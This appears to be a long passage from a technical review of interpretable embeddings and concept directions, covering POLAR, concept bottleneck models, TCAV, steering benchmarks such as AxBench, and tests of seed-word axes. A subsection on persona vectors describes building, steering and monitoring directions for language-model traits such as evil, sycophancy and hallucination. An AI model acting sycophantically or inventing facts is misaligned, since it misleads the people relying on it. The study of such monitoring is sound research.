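In the main tests, which used all the pairs, Mathew and colleagues compared POLAR with the original vectors on eight tasks, including classifying news articles, judging the sentiment of sentences and completing word analogies. They ran each task with both word2vec and GloVe, and accuracy changed by less than 5 percent of its original value in all 16 comparisons. The largest loss was on analogies with word2vec, from 0.740 to 0.704, and the largest gain was on separating Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, from 0.812 to 0.849.

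Results on word similarity tests varied more. These tests compare the cosine between two words' vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The correlation rose on seven of nine datasets with GloVe, by as much as 22 percent, but fell on eight of nine with word2vec, by as much as 13 percent.

Mathew and colleagues then asked people whether the labels fit. For each of 100 random words, they took the five axes on which POLAR gave the word its largest values in either direction. They mixed these with five axes drawn at random from the bottom half of the word's ranking. Three annotators each chose the five axes that best described the word. The axis with the most votes was one of POLAR's five 87.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two most popular axes both came from POLAR's five 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent by chance. The five most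 popular axes matched all of POLAR's five for only 8.6 percent of the words, still far above chance. The annotators agreed with each other on only 2.4 axes per word on average.

This is evidence that large values go with relevant labels, but the test was easy. The rival axes were among those where the word had its smallest values, so POLAR only had to separate its best candidates from axes with little connection to the word. Using axes ranked sixth to fiftieth as rivals would have tested whether the order near the top is meaningful. The annotators also chose axes but not poles, so a word at the wrong end of a relevant axis would still have counted as a success.

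Even so, POLAR sometimes failed to pick the axes that annotators preferred. For *unlock*, they chose *fee*–*freebie* and *power*–*weakness*, both from the bottom half of POLAR's ranking, over its suggestions, which included *curve*–*square* and *innocent*–*trouble*. Mathew and colleagues attribute this to the text used to train the original vectors. The algebra may also contribute, since a word's value on each axis depends on all the other axes.

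### Why preserved accuracy does not validate the labels

The accuracy results say much less about the labels than the human test does. Suppose a linear classifier makes its prediction from c · w + b, where c contains its weights and b is a constant. If the axes span the space, w equals Dᵀe, so

c · w + b = c · (Dᵀe) + b = (Dc) · e + b

A classifier with the weights Dc therefore makes exactly the same predictions from the new coordinates. This result doesn't depend on what the axes mean. It also holds for 1,468 random directions, because they are practically certain to span a 300-dimensional space. Shuffling the 1,468 labels among the coordinates would also leave every accuracy figure unchanged.

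The results still changed by a few percent because the transformation stretches the space. Stretching affects non-linear classifiers, linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, and cosines. It must also explain the gains in word similarity with GloVe, because the new coordinates contain no information that the old ones lacked.

With fewer axes than dimensions, random directions lose something, but often not much. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, put a limit on the loss. They studied concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first score an image on named concepts and then predict its class from those scores alone. For k random directions in a space of d dimensions, the expected squared error in imitating a linear classifier with weights c is at most

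λ (1 − k/d) ‖c‖²

where λ is the variance of the data in the direction where it varies most. The limit falls steadily as k grows and reaches zero at k = d.

In practice, random directions do well long before that. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reported the effect for random concepts used to tell even digits from odd ones. Accuracy rose toward the 99 percent that a similar model reached from the raw pixels. It rose less when each concept gave only a 0 or a 1. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), 64 random concepts were enough to sort small photographs into ten classes with 90 percent accuracy.

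*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) compares random directions with several published sets of named concepts on a task with 100 classes. With equal numbers of each, the named concepts were only marginally more accurate. The paper also explains why fewer than d directions can be enough. If the data lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random directions are enough to rebuild every vector exactly using a pseudoinverse, as POLAR does.

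They also showed that a trained classifier can hide wrong labels. They used artificial images of objects, such as a red striped square, whose true colour, texture and shape are known. When they learned the concept directions from very different images, such as abstract patterns, a classifier trained on the resulting scores was still 100 percent accurate. When they replaced the classifier with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the classes, accuracy fell to 21 percent. With concept labels from an automatic object detector, it fell from 100 to 4 percent, where guessing would give 2.8 percent. The trained classifier had learned to compensate for the wrong scores, which a fixed rule can't do.

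Accuracy is more informative when there are few axes, because a few random directions can't hold all the information. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models that use about five concepts per decision. But the concept labels in their own method still reveal the class, because the object detector searches each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all the concept names in this method with random phrases such as *bird pizza*, and found images that the model still classified correctly using only one or two of these phrases.

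Different labels can also lead to nearly the same accuracy. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) had a language model write a list of concepts for an image classifier twice. Accuracy was 71.95 percent with the first list and 71.89 percent with the second, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. Treating accuracy as validation would therefore mean accepting both explanations.

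The same caution applies to newer versions of POLAR's approach. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) found that classification was much more accurate when each image vector was rebuilt from a few concepts than when images were scored by their similarity to each concept. This favours solving over projecting for classification, but it doesn't show which method measures the concepts better. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) aims to preserve the similarities between images rather than rebuild each vector exactly. Preserving this geometry doesn't establish that the axes match their labels.

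A fairer test of POLAR would compare, say, 100 antonym axes with 100 random directions. POLAR's "random selection" does not do this, because it still picks real antonym pairs. Even if the antonym axes clearly performed better, that would only show that they capture useful information, not that their labels are correct, because shuffling the labels would not change the result.

### Dimensions written as questions

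In POLAR, the label does not affect the calculation once the user has chosen the seed words. Newer methods for sentences and documents let users describe a dimension in plain language. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) asks a language model a list of yes/no questions about each text and records the answers as ones and zeros. If the user asks whether a text is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it reports research, a sentence about a study of exercise and health becomes (1, 0, 1). The user doesn't need to supply opposites and can write questions for the problem at hand, but rewording a question can change the answers. In an experiment on predicting brain activity from language, 29 questions did better than an older set of 985 readable features.

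Representing texts for general use requires far more questions, and having a language model answer them all for every text takes a lot of computation. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) therefore groups similar texts into clusters, has a language model write questions that distinguish the clusters, and trains a smaller model to predict the answers. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same approach. For each question, a language model answers for 100 sample texts, and a small model learns to predict the answer from a text's ordinary embedding. As in POLAR, the result is a number computed from the original vector, which the method then rounds to 0 or 1. The question's wording affects the result only through those 100 answers.

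The threshold for rounding answers to "yes" or "no" that gives the best task accuracy may not give the most correct labels. Oda and colleagues got their best task results by counting an answer as "yes" whenever its predicted probability was above 30 percent. The model may have given many of those answers a higher probability of being "no". Oda and colleagues warn that people may disagree with the recorded answers if the threshold is too low.

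Long lists of questions are also hard to read. With 9,614 questions, pairs of sentences in one set of tests shared an average of 449 "yes" answers, which a person would have to read to see why the sentences count as similar. Oda and colleagues arrange their questions in four levels, from 213 general questions to 13,914 specific ones, and replace specific questions with general ones when explaining a result. In one example, a question about health conditions becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", which has a somewhat different meaning. The third level, with 3,462 questions, gave the best balance between accuracy and the amount of reading. Oda and colleagues checked only samples of the questions by hand.

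Another method replaces the questions with example texts. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) represents each text by its similarity to a few hundred "anchor" texts, which it samples automatically but which a user could also supply. With 500 anchors, the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity was 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the 9,614 questions and 0.86 for the original embedding. A high similarity to an anchor shows that the two texts are alike, but not in what respect. Small sets worked well only when the anchors differed widely from one another. With 800 anchors, ones picked at random did about as well as carefully spread ones, much as random directions do in concept bottleneck models.

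Some recent methods use plain-language descriptions but don't produce one number per concept. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) has a language model write a rubric for organising the information in each input. Most versions then turn the organised text into an ordinary embedding, whose coordinates no longer have names. Only a version that outputs a table keeps separate features. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025) gives each named aspect of a scientific text its own vector instead of one number, and trains a language model to translate that vector back into a sentence. *iBERT* (2025) learns its readable components during training, so the user has to work out what they mean.

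With only a few features, a person can check each value directly. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) uses a language model to develop ten yes/no features for each task and feeds the answers to a simple linear classifier. For predicting credit risk, many of the features are numerical thresholds, so someone with an applicant's credit report can check those answers. When a language model classified the same applicants directly, it labelled 81 percent as at risk, although only half were.

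## Directions for user-defined concepts inside neural networks

A network that classifies photographs has no vector for the word *striped*, so a user can't build an axis for stripes from seed words. The user can instead supply photographs of striped things and photographs of other things. The network computes hidden states for both groups, and the direction from one group to the other serves as the axis. The same approach works in language models, where the examples can be sentences or whole answers.

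Hidden states also allow tests that fixed word vectors do not, because the network's later layers compute the output from hidden states. A user can check whether the output depends on the direction, and shift a hidden state along it to see how the output changes.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known version of this method. They wanted people with little knowledge of machine learning to be able to find out which concepts matter to a trained network. To learn whether stripes help a network recognise zebras, the user works through five steps:

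1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the hidden states at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of hidden states. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the hidden state moved slightly along that vector.
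5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

The formula for step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Here v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. The gradient, ∇h(x), lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the hidden state increases. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a step of 0.01 along the vector raises the zebra score by about 0.01.

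Kim and colleagues call the share in step 5 the TCAV score, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". A score near 1 means that moving toward the concept almost always favours the class, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. The network need not have been trained to label the concept. Using only 30 search-engine pictures per concept, they found that arms mattered more for recognising dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. They also found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to recognising aprons.

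A linear classifier can draw a boundary between any two sets of pictures, even two random ones, so the method always returns a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random pictures each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed misleadingly high scores linking dots to zebras.

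The test is easy to pass when there are many runs. If the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is statistically significant, even though an effect that small hardly matters. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct baseline, comparing the concept's score with the scores of vectors trained to separate random pictures from other random pictures.

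Neither comparison can detect a problem with the concept examples. If every striped picture also shows an animal, each of the 500 vectors can partly encode animals. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits and ties.

To check TCAV scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, and tested them on pictures without captions. The networks still recognised cabs well, so they must have relied mainly on the picture for that class, and the picture's TCAV score was also high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose with it. Kim and colleagues also showed 50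 people heat maps showing which pixels influenced the predictions of two of the networks. From these maps, people correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

### Different layers and different examples

A user has to choose a layer, and the results can be opposite at different layers. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, with solid red squares as one of the classes. According to the TCAV scores, crosses had a positive influence on this class at one layer and a negative influence at another, even though the concept classifiers for shapes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer.

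Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are with a score that is 1 when a concept's influence has the same direction in all layers and 0 when the layers are evenly split. The score averaged 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for photographs. But it was 0.5 or lower for 23 percent of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial images and 14 percent in the photographs, which means that the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite direction from the rest. They suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept and recommend testing several layers.

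The choice of examples can matter even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) built directions for 32 concepts in a single network, once from each of two public photo collections. The directions identified their concepts well within their own collection, with average AUCs of 92 and 88 percent. But the two directions for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.08. For *rock* the cosine was slightly negative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is because the collections have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of the pictures in one collection and 0.5 percent in the other.

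The examples without the concept also affect the direction. In a study of skin cancer images, Nicolson and colleagues built directions for features that doctors look for, such as regular and irregular streaks. The classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate when the examples without the feature were random skin images, and 60 to 75 percent accurate when they were images in which experts had marked the feature as absent. With the expert-marked images, however, the directions for the regular and irregular forms of a feature were often more similar to each other than to any other direction, although the two forms have opposite medical meanings.

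This is probably because both directions started from the same "absent" images and so pointed toward the presence of the feature. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts. A user who wants to distinguish regular from irregular streaks can train the classifier directly on those two groups. Kim and colleagues had proposed this variant for related concepts. As with opposite words, the resulting direction leaves out much of what the two groups share.

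The variation that comes from choosing random examples is easier to reduce. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and found the same pattern in experiments with images, text and tables. But more random examples from the same collection can't fix the mismatch that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, because they only make that collection's direction more precise.

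The TCAV score may stay unstable even when the vector is stable, because the score depends only on the sign of S for each picture. Suppose S is 3, 0.01, 0.02 and −0.5 for four zebra pictures. Three values are positive, so the score is 0.75. A tiny change in the vector's direction could make the two small values negative and lower the score to 0.25. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of several runs, each with a modest number of random examples.

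Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue in *α-TCAV* that dividing the examples among several runs makes each vector noisier. They use all the examples to compute one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that values near zero count as about half. With one setting of this curve, the same tilt changes the zebra score only from 0.58 to 0.57.

### When users mean different things

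Differences between example sets can also reflect real differences between people. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert et al., 2022) applied concept activation vectors to subjective tags, such as *funny* for a film. A recommender system learns a vector for each film from people's ratings. Films that users tagged as funny can serve as the concept examples, and the resulting direction gives every film a funniness score.

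Göpfert and colleagues distinguished two ways users can disagree about a tag. Some users agree about which of two films is funnier but differ in how funny a film must be before they tag it "funny". One direction is enough for these users, with a separate threshold for each. Other users mean different kinds of humour, so they would rank the films differently and need different directions. The method can associate different senses of a tag with different users.

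In tests on simulated and real data, the directions captured what users meant by their tags and improved recommendations when users asked for changes such as a funnier film. The simulated data provide a clearer check on meaning because the researchers know what each simulated user means by a tag, whereas they can only infer a real user's meaning from behaviour.

### Difference in means

In language models, researchers often find a direction by subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's, as with two groups of seed words, instead of training a classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this difference in means gave more stable directions than trained classifiers for the same computing time. The difference also includes whatever tends to occur alongside the concept, as any group average does. This may be one reason why such directions were the best for reading named concepts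 in *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026).

The user must again choose a layer, and also a position in the text, because each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own hidden state at every layer. The last token is a common choice, since its hidden state can draw on all the preceding text. For traits that show up throughout an answer, the user can instead average the hidden states of all its tokens.

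In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave language models 1,280 short logical arguments to classify as valid or invalid. They took the hidden state at the last token before each answer, then subtracted the average for "invalid" answers from the average for "valid" ones. They grouped the arguments by the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, because they wanted a direction for what the model treats as valid.

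They tested the direction by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it runs. They added the direction when the model had answered "invalid" and subtracted it when the model had answered "valid". In Qwen2.5-32B, this changed almost no answers at early layers and nearly all answers at some late layers.

The high success rate at late layers may be partly due to the choice of position, because a late hidden state just before the model answers probably already contains the answer. A direction built there could switch the answer without affecting the reasoning behind it. Bertolazzi and colleagues ruled out a general yes-or-no direction, since the validity direction had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the directions for two unrelated classification tasks.

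### Persona vectors

Collecting examples by hand takes time. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for character traits, so the user only has to describe a trait in plain language. The paper focuses on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts).

A language model uses the description to write five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to show the trait and one to avoid it. It also writes 40 questions that could bring out the trait, half for building the vector and half for testing it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another language model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the method discards answers that don't match their instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the average hidden states for the remaining answers under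 the two kinds of instruction.

Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that subtraction could help when fine-tuning has introduced unwanted traits. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors for monitoring. A hidden state's projection onto the vector just before the model answered correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. When they fine-tuned models on different datasets, the shift along the vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in the trait.

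Much of the correlation in the first result came from the contrast between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. The correlation was weaker among prompts of the same kind, so the vectors are less reliable for detecting subtle changes.

The user writes the description of sycophancy, but a language model writes the instructions and rates the answers, so the user only partly controls what counts as sycophancy. Someone with an unusual idea of sycophancy would have to read the generated instructions and answers to check whether they match it. The positive examples come from a model told to show the trait, so the vector may partly represent role-playing.

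Later work used the same procedure for the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. It built one vector for each pole of each dimension, ten in all, and found that adding and subtracting them could produce combinations of traits.

### Reading, use and control

People who build these directions make three different claims about them. Each claim needs its own test.

| Claim | A suitable test | Evidence against the claim |
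|---|---|---|
| Reading: the hidden states contain information about the concept | Score new examples whose labels are known | The direction does no better than one built from random examples |
| Use: the model relies on the concept to produce its output | Change or remove the concept and compare the outputs | The output stays the same |
| Control: moving along the direction changes behaviour as intended | Add the direction while the model runs and assess the results | Behaviour stays the same, changes in other ways, or changes as much with a random direction |

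Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show that a concept can be readable inside a network that has not learned to use it. They trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions, including melanomas, and then added an artificial microscope lens to some of the test photographs. The network had never seen the lens in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. The lens was still readable in the early layers because it was in the picture.

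They then made the lens appear increasingly often with melanoma in the test photographs, and the share of importance that a linear classifier assigned to the lens rose to as much as 12 percent. The network's late layers distinguish melanoma from other lesions, so a classifier can use signs of melanoma to predict that the lens is present. Two kinds of concept activation vector also gave the lens substantial importance.

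Rane and colleagues' own method divides the variation in a layer's hidden states among all the concepts and the diagnosis at once, and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. In the last two layers, it assigned less than 1 percent to the lens. In another network, which they had trained with the lens in 40 percent of the melanoma photographs, the lens's share remained large through to the output.

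A TCAV score comes closer than a reading test to measuring whether a network uses a concept, because it considers the effect on the output. But it measures the effect of the whole vector, including any other concept mixed into it. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with artificial images in which every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could also have other colours. The score for *red* was high for the class of striped triangles. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on redness. The vector for *red* was similar to the one for *triangle*, and the score reflected the triangles.

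Changing the input directly avoids this problem. When Kim and colleagues removed the captions from their pictures, the change in accuracy showed how much the networks relied on the captions, regardless of which direction a classifier had found. This method works best for concepts that a person can remove without changing anything else, which is much easier for a caption in a picture than for sarcasm in a paragraph.

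### AxBench

Before 2025, most tests of steering covered only a few methods and a narrow set of tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on reading and control, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model generated the examples from short concept descriptions. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept.

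For the reading test, each method scored new texts, and Wu and colleagues calculated the AUC. Some texts without the concept were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense.

For the control test, Wu and colleagues steered the model while it responded to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. They tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and reported the results on the other half.

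| Method | Reading (AUC, percent) | Control (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 94.2 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 94.0 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 93.8 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 92.9 | 0.894 |
| Counting words | 91.4 | – |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Sparse autoencoder, existing labels | 69.5 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, chosen with examples | 91.7 | 0.157 |

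Difference in means and the linear classifier were equally good at reading, but difference in means scored more than twice as high on control. Both were far behind simply asking for the concept in the prompt. A small example shows why a direction that reads well may steer badly. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, both of which contain the same random disturbance n, and the concept adds 1 to the first number only:

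with the concept: (1 + n, n)

without it: (n, n)

A classifier can remove the disturbance by subtracting the second number from the first. Its direction is then (1, −1), which gives a score of 1 for every example with the concept and 0 for every example without it. But adding (1, −1) to a hidden state also lowers the second number, which the concept never affects. The difference in means is (1, 0). It detects the concept less accurately because the disturbance remains in the score, but adding it changes only the first number, as the concept does. This may explain part of the gap in AxBench, although Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

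Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to produce texts that contain it. It had by far the best control score of any method that adds a direction to the hidden states, so choosing the direction by its effect on the output helps with control.

Counting words, without using the model's hidden states, gave an AUC of 91.4 percent, which makes the high reading scores less impressive. Wu and colleagues point out that word counting benefits from statistical regularities in text written by a language model. A direction that scores 94 percent may therefore detect little more than typical vocabulary, and a word-counting baseline is needed before concluding that it detects anything more.

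### How reliable steering is

The sparse autoencoders in AxBench learn directions without concept labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns many directions, called features, and reconstructs each hidden state from a few of them. People or language models then label the features. The AxBench concepts came from such labels, but the features performed badly. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the quality of the labels.

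Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that better feature labels improve steering a lot. They ran posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange through Gemma-2-9B and matched features to the tags users had given the posts, such as *baseball*. They used a separate score to select features likely to affect the model's output. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench's scale but below prompting.

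Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters, so every concept they tested had a suitable feature in the model. A user who starts with a concept may find that no feature fits it, so this improvement may not extend to every concept.

Choosing a steering strength is also difficult. In AxBench, stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, raising the strength made the concept come through better at first, then worse. There may be no strength at which the model expresses the concept clearly and still does its task well. A study that reports only how often the concept appears would miss the decline in instruction following.

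Steering along a direction can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) tried to make TinyLlama, a small language model, use more common or rarer words. The table shows how far each direction shifted word frequency at the same layer, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that word frequency shifted as intended.

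| Direction | Shift in word frequency |
|---|---|
| Difference in means between common and rare words | 1.67 |
| Axis derived from recordings of brain activity | 0.92 |
| Linear classifier trained on text | −0.30 |
| Random direction | −0.02 |

The random direction had no detectable effect, so arbitrary disturbance of the hidden states does not explain the other shifts. The direction from the text classifier moved word frequency the wrong way. The two successful directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.01), so a direction can steer successfully without being the only one in the model that represents the concept.

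The results also depended on the layer and the model. The brain-derived axis raised Andric's hidden-state measure of word frequency by 0.55 standard deviations at layer 11 of TinyLlama but lowered it by 0.85 at layer 4. It had no clear effect in GPT-2. Andric suggests that the change of sign may come from the way the analysis orients its axes or from real differences between layers. A user therefore needs to check the sign for each layer and model.

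The near-perfect steering that Bertolazzi and colleagues achieved is compatible with the low scores in AxBench, because their task was much easier. Their steering only had to switch an answer between two options, while AxBench requires a fluent response that follows an instruction and includes a new concept. Success on a two-way choice is therefore weak evidence of how well steering works in longer responses.

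Steering can also change more than the user intended. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built a direction for plausibility, meaning whether a statement is true in the real world. Its average cosine with the validity direction was between 0.53 and 0.64, and adding it also changed the models' judgments of validity. Kozlowski and colleagues saw similar side effects when they moved words' vectors along one axis.

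The models also confused validity with plausibility in their answers. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it correctly accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61 percent of those with an implausible one. Across models, those with more similar directions for validity and plausibility tended to confuse the two more. Bertolazzi and colleagues then used the directions to build a correction that separates the two concepts. Steering with it reduced the confusion and made the models' judgments of validity more accurate.

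## Testing whether an axis separates the intended words

An axis from safe to dangerous should put safe words toward one end and dangerous words toward the other. A test of this needs words other than the seed words used to define the axis, and a comparison with chance, because seed words land at their own ends even when they have nothing in common.

### Why the seeds cannot test their own axis

Suppose ten words have vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in a space of 300 dimensions. A user puts five of them at one pole, p₁ to p₅, and five at the other, q₁ to q₅. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

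a = (p₁ + … + p₅)/5 − (q₁ + … + q₅)/5

The dot product of the seed p₁ with this axis is

p₁ · a = (p₁ · p₁)/5 + (p₁ · p₂ + … + p₁ · p₅)/5 − (p₁ · q₁ + … + p₁ · q₅)/5

The term from p₁ itself, (p₁ · p₁)/5, is exactly 0.2, because a vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself. The rest contains nine dot products between unrelated vectors. Each averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058. The sum of nine has a standard deviation three times as large, 0.173, and dividing by 5 reduces it to 0.035.

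So each p has a dot product of about 0.2 with the axis, and each q about −0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.035. Zero is almost six standard deviations from both values, so the two groups practically never overlap. Dividing the dot products by the axis's length, about 0.63, gives projection scores of about 0.32 and −0.32.

A new random word was not used to build the axis, so it is equally likely to fall toward either pole. Its projection score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.058.

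Adding more seeds only slowly lowers the scores that random seeds get on the axis built from them. With n random seeds per pole, a seed's projection score is about 1/√(2n), which is 0.71 for one seed per pole and 0.10 for fifty. It falls to 0.058, the typical size of a new word's score, only at 150 seeds per pole. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derived the same effect for difference vectors. If a user normalises N unrelated differences and averages them, each difference's cosine with the result averages √(1/N), which is 0.45 for five pairs and 0.14 for fifty.

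*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) measures an axis's coherence by ranking the whole vocabulary along it, calculating the mean rank of the seeds at each pole, and rescaling the difference between the two means to run from 0 to 1. The paper tests 178 seed sets from 18 widely cited papers on bias, along with artificial sets, each made of a random word and its four nearest neighbours.

In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, the axis between *distinctions, similarities, friction, parallels, similarity* and *murder, rape, manslaughter, felony, assault* had a coherence of 1.000 after rounding, even though this contrast is not a recognizable concept. A published pair of female and male seed sets had a coherence of 0.909 in vectors trained on Wikipedia.

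A low coherence score can reveal a bad set of seeds, but a high score can't show that a set is good. Two published lists of Black and white surnames scored only 0.050, and both lists contain *Harris* and *Robinson*. Another pair of female and male sets, with rare words such as *countrywoman* and *sororal*, scored 0.375.

Antoniak and Mimno also found that axes between similar seed sets are weaker. Across their artificial sets, the cosine between the two poles' average vectors correlated at −0.67 with the share of variation that the first principal component explained. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, re-created the unpublished code and repeated the analysis on all four original text collections. The relationship held for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but it was nearly absent or slightly reversed in the two collections of book reviews. In all four collections,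 coherence fell as the seed sets became more similar.

### How parallel the seed pairs are

A user can learn more by comparing the seed pairs with one another than by comparing them with the axis they produced. In 2023, the sociologists Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston proposed a measure for this called PairDir, which is the average cosine between the difference vectors of different pairs. It is 1 if all the differences are parallel and about 0 if they are unrelated. The differences (3, 1) and (3, 0) from the safe-to-dangerous example have a PairDir of 0.95. Boutyline and Johnston found that PairDir explained the accuracy of axes better than other measures of reliability.

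text2map, a software package for analysing text, includes PairDir. Its documentation repeats one of Boutyline and Johnston's examples, an axis from soft to hard in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The table shows each pair's average cosine with the other seven.

| Seed pair | Average cosine with the other pairs |
|---|---|
| *soft*–*hard* | 0.297 |
| *softest*–*hardest* | 0.256 |
| *softer*–*harder* | 0.229 |
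| *supple*–*tough* | 0.192 |
| *fluffy*–*firm* | 0.144 |
| *pliable*–*rigid* | 0.124 |
| *mushy*–*solid* | 0.110 |
| *delicate*–*dense* | −0.004 |
| All eight pairs | 0.169 |

*Delicate* and *dense* are not really opposites, and their difference is unrelated to those of the other pairs. The three highest-scoring pairs are forms of the same two words, which is probably part of why they agree. Adding *softer* and *harder* to a set raises PairDir without adding much evidence about softness.

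Comparing each pair with the finished axis would make the agreement look much better. According to a formula that Fournier and colleagues derived, the average cosine between N normalised differences and their own mean is

√(1/N + PairDir × (N − 1)/N)

For the soft-to-hard set this is 0.52. Eight unrelated pairs would give 0.35, although their PairDir would be about 0.

To improve the set, Boutyline and Johnston decided to replace *delicate*. They paired *dense* with each of about 100,000 other words and calculated PairDir for each pair. From the 100 highest-scoring words, they then looked for the one that best expressed the intended contrast with *dense*. A person has to make this choice because a pair scores highly when it agrees with the other pairs, whatever they have in common. Choosing seeds by score is also risky because the user may keep searching until the axis gives the expected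 result.

The text2map documentation includes a smaller search with 100 random words. The best candidate pair, *vomitous*–*dense*, scored 0.057, higher than *delicate*–*dense*. But the search left *delicate*–*dense* in the set, so every candidate pair shared the word *dense* with one of the eight existing pairs. Two differences that share one word but are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of 0.5 if all the word vectors are equally long. That one cosine adds about 0.06 to an average over eight comparisons, which is enough to explain the best score.

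The same effect distorts PairDir when text2map is set to pair every word at one pole with every word at the other. In text2map's own example, with four words per pole, this option raises PairDir from 0.139 to 0.275. Each of the 16 pairs shares a word with six of the other 15, so even eight completely unrelated words would score 0.2. Scores for different seed sets are therefore comparable only if they use the same pairing option.

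### Parallel pairs without a common relation

Fournier and colleagues measured how parallel meaningless pairs can be. They used the same average cosine measure as PairDir, also on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Their real pairs came from a standard collection of 40 relations with 50 pairs each. Some relations are grammatical, such as singular to plural, and others depend on facts, such as country to capital. To make meaningless pairs, they broke up the real ones in several ways.

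| Word pairs | Grammatical endings | Facts about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 0.295 | 0.198 |
| Same words, partners shuffled | 0.111 | 0.170 |
| Start and end words from different relations of the same type | 0.147 | 0.260 |
| Start words replaced with random words | 0.090 | 0.204 |
| Both words random | 0.000 | 0.000 |

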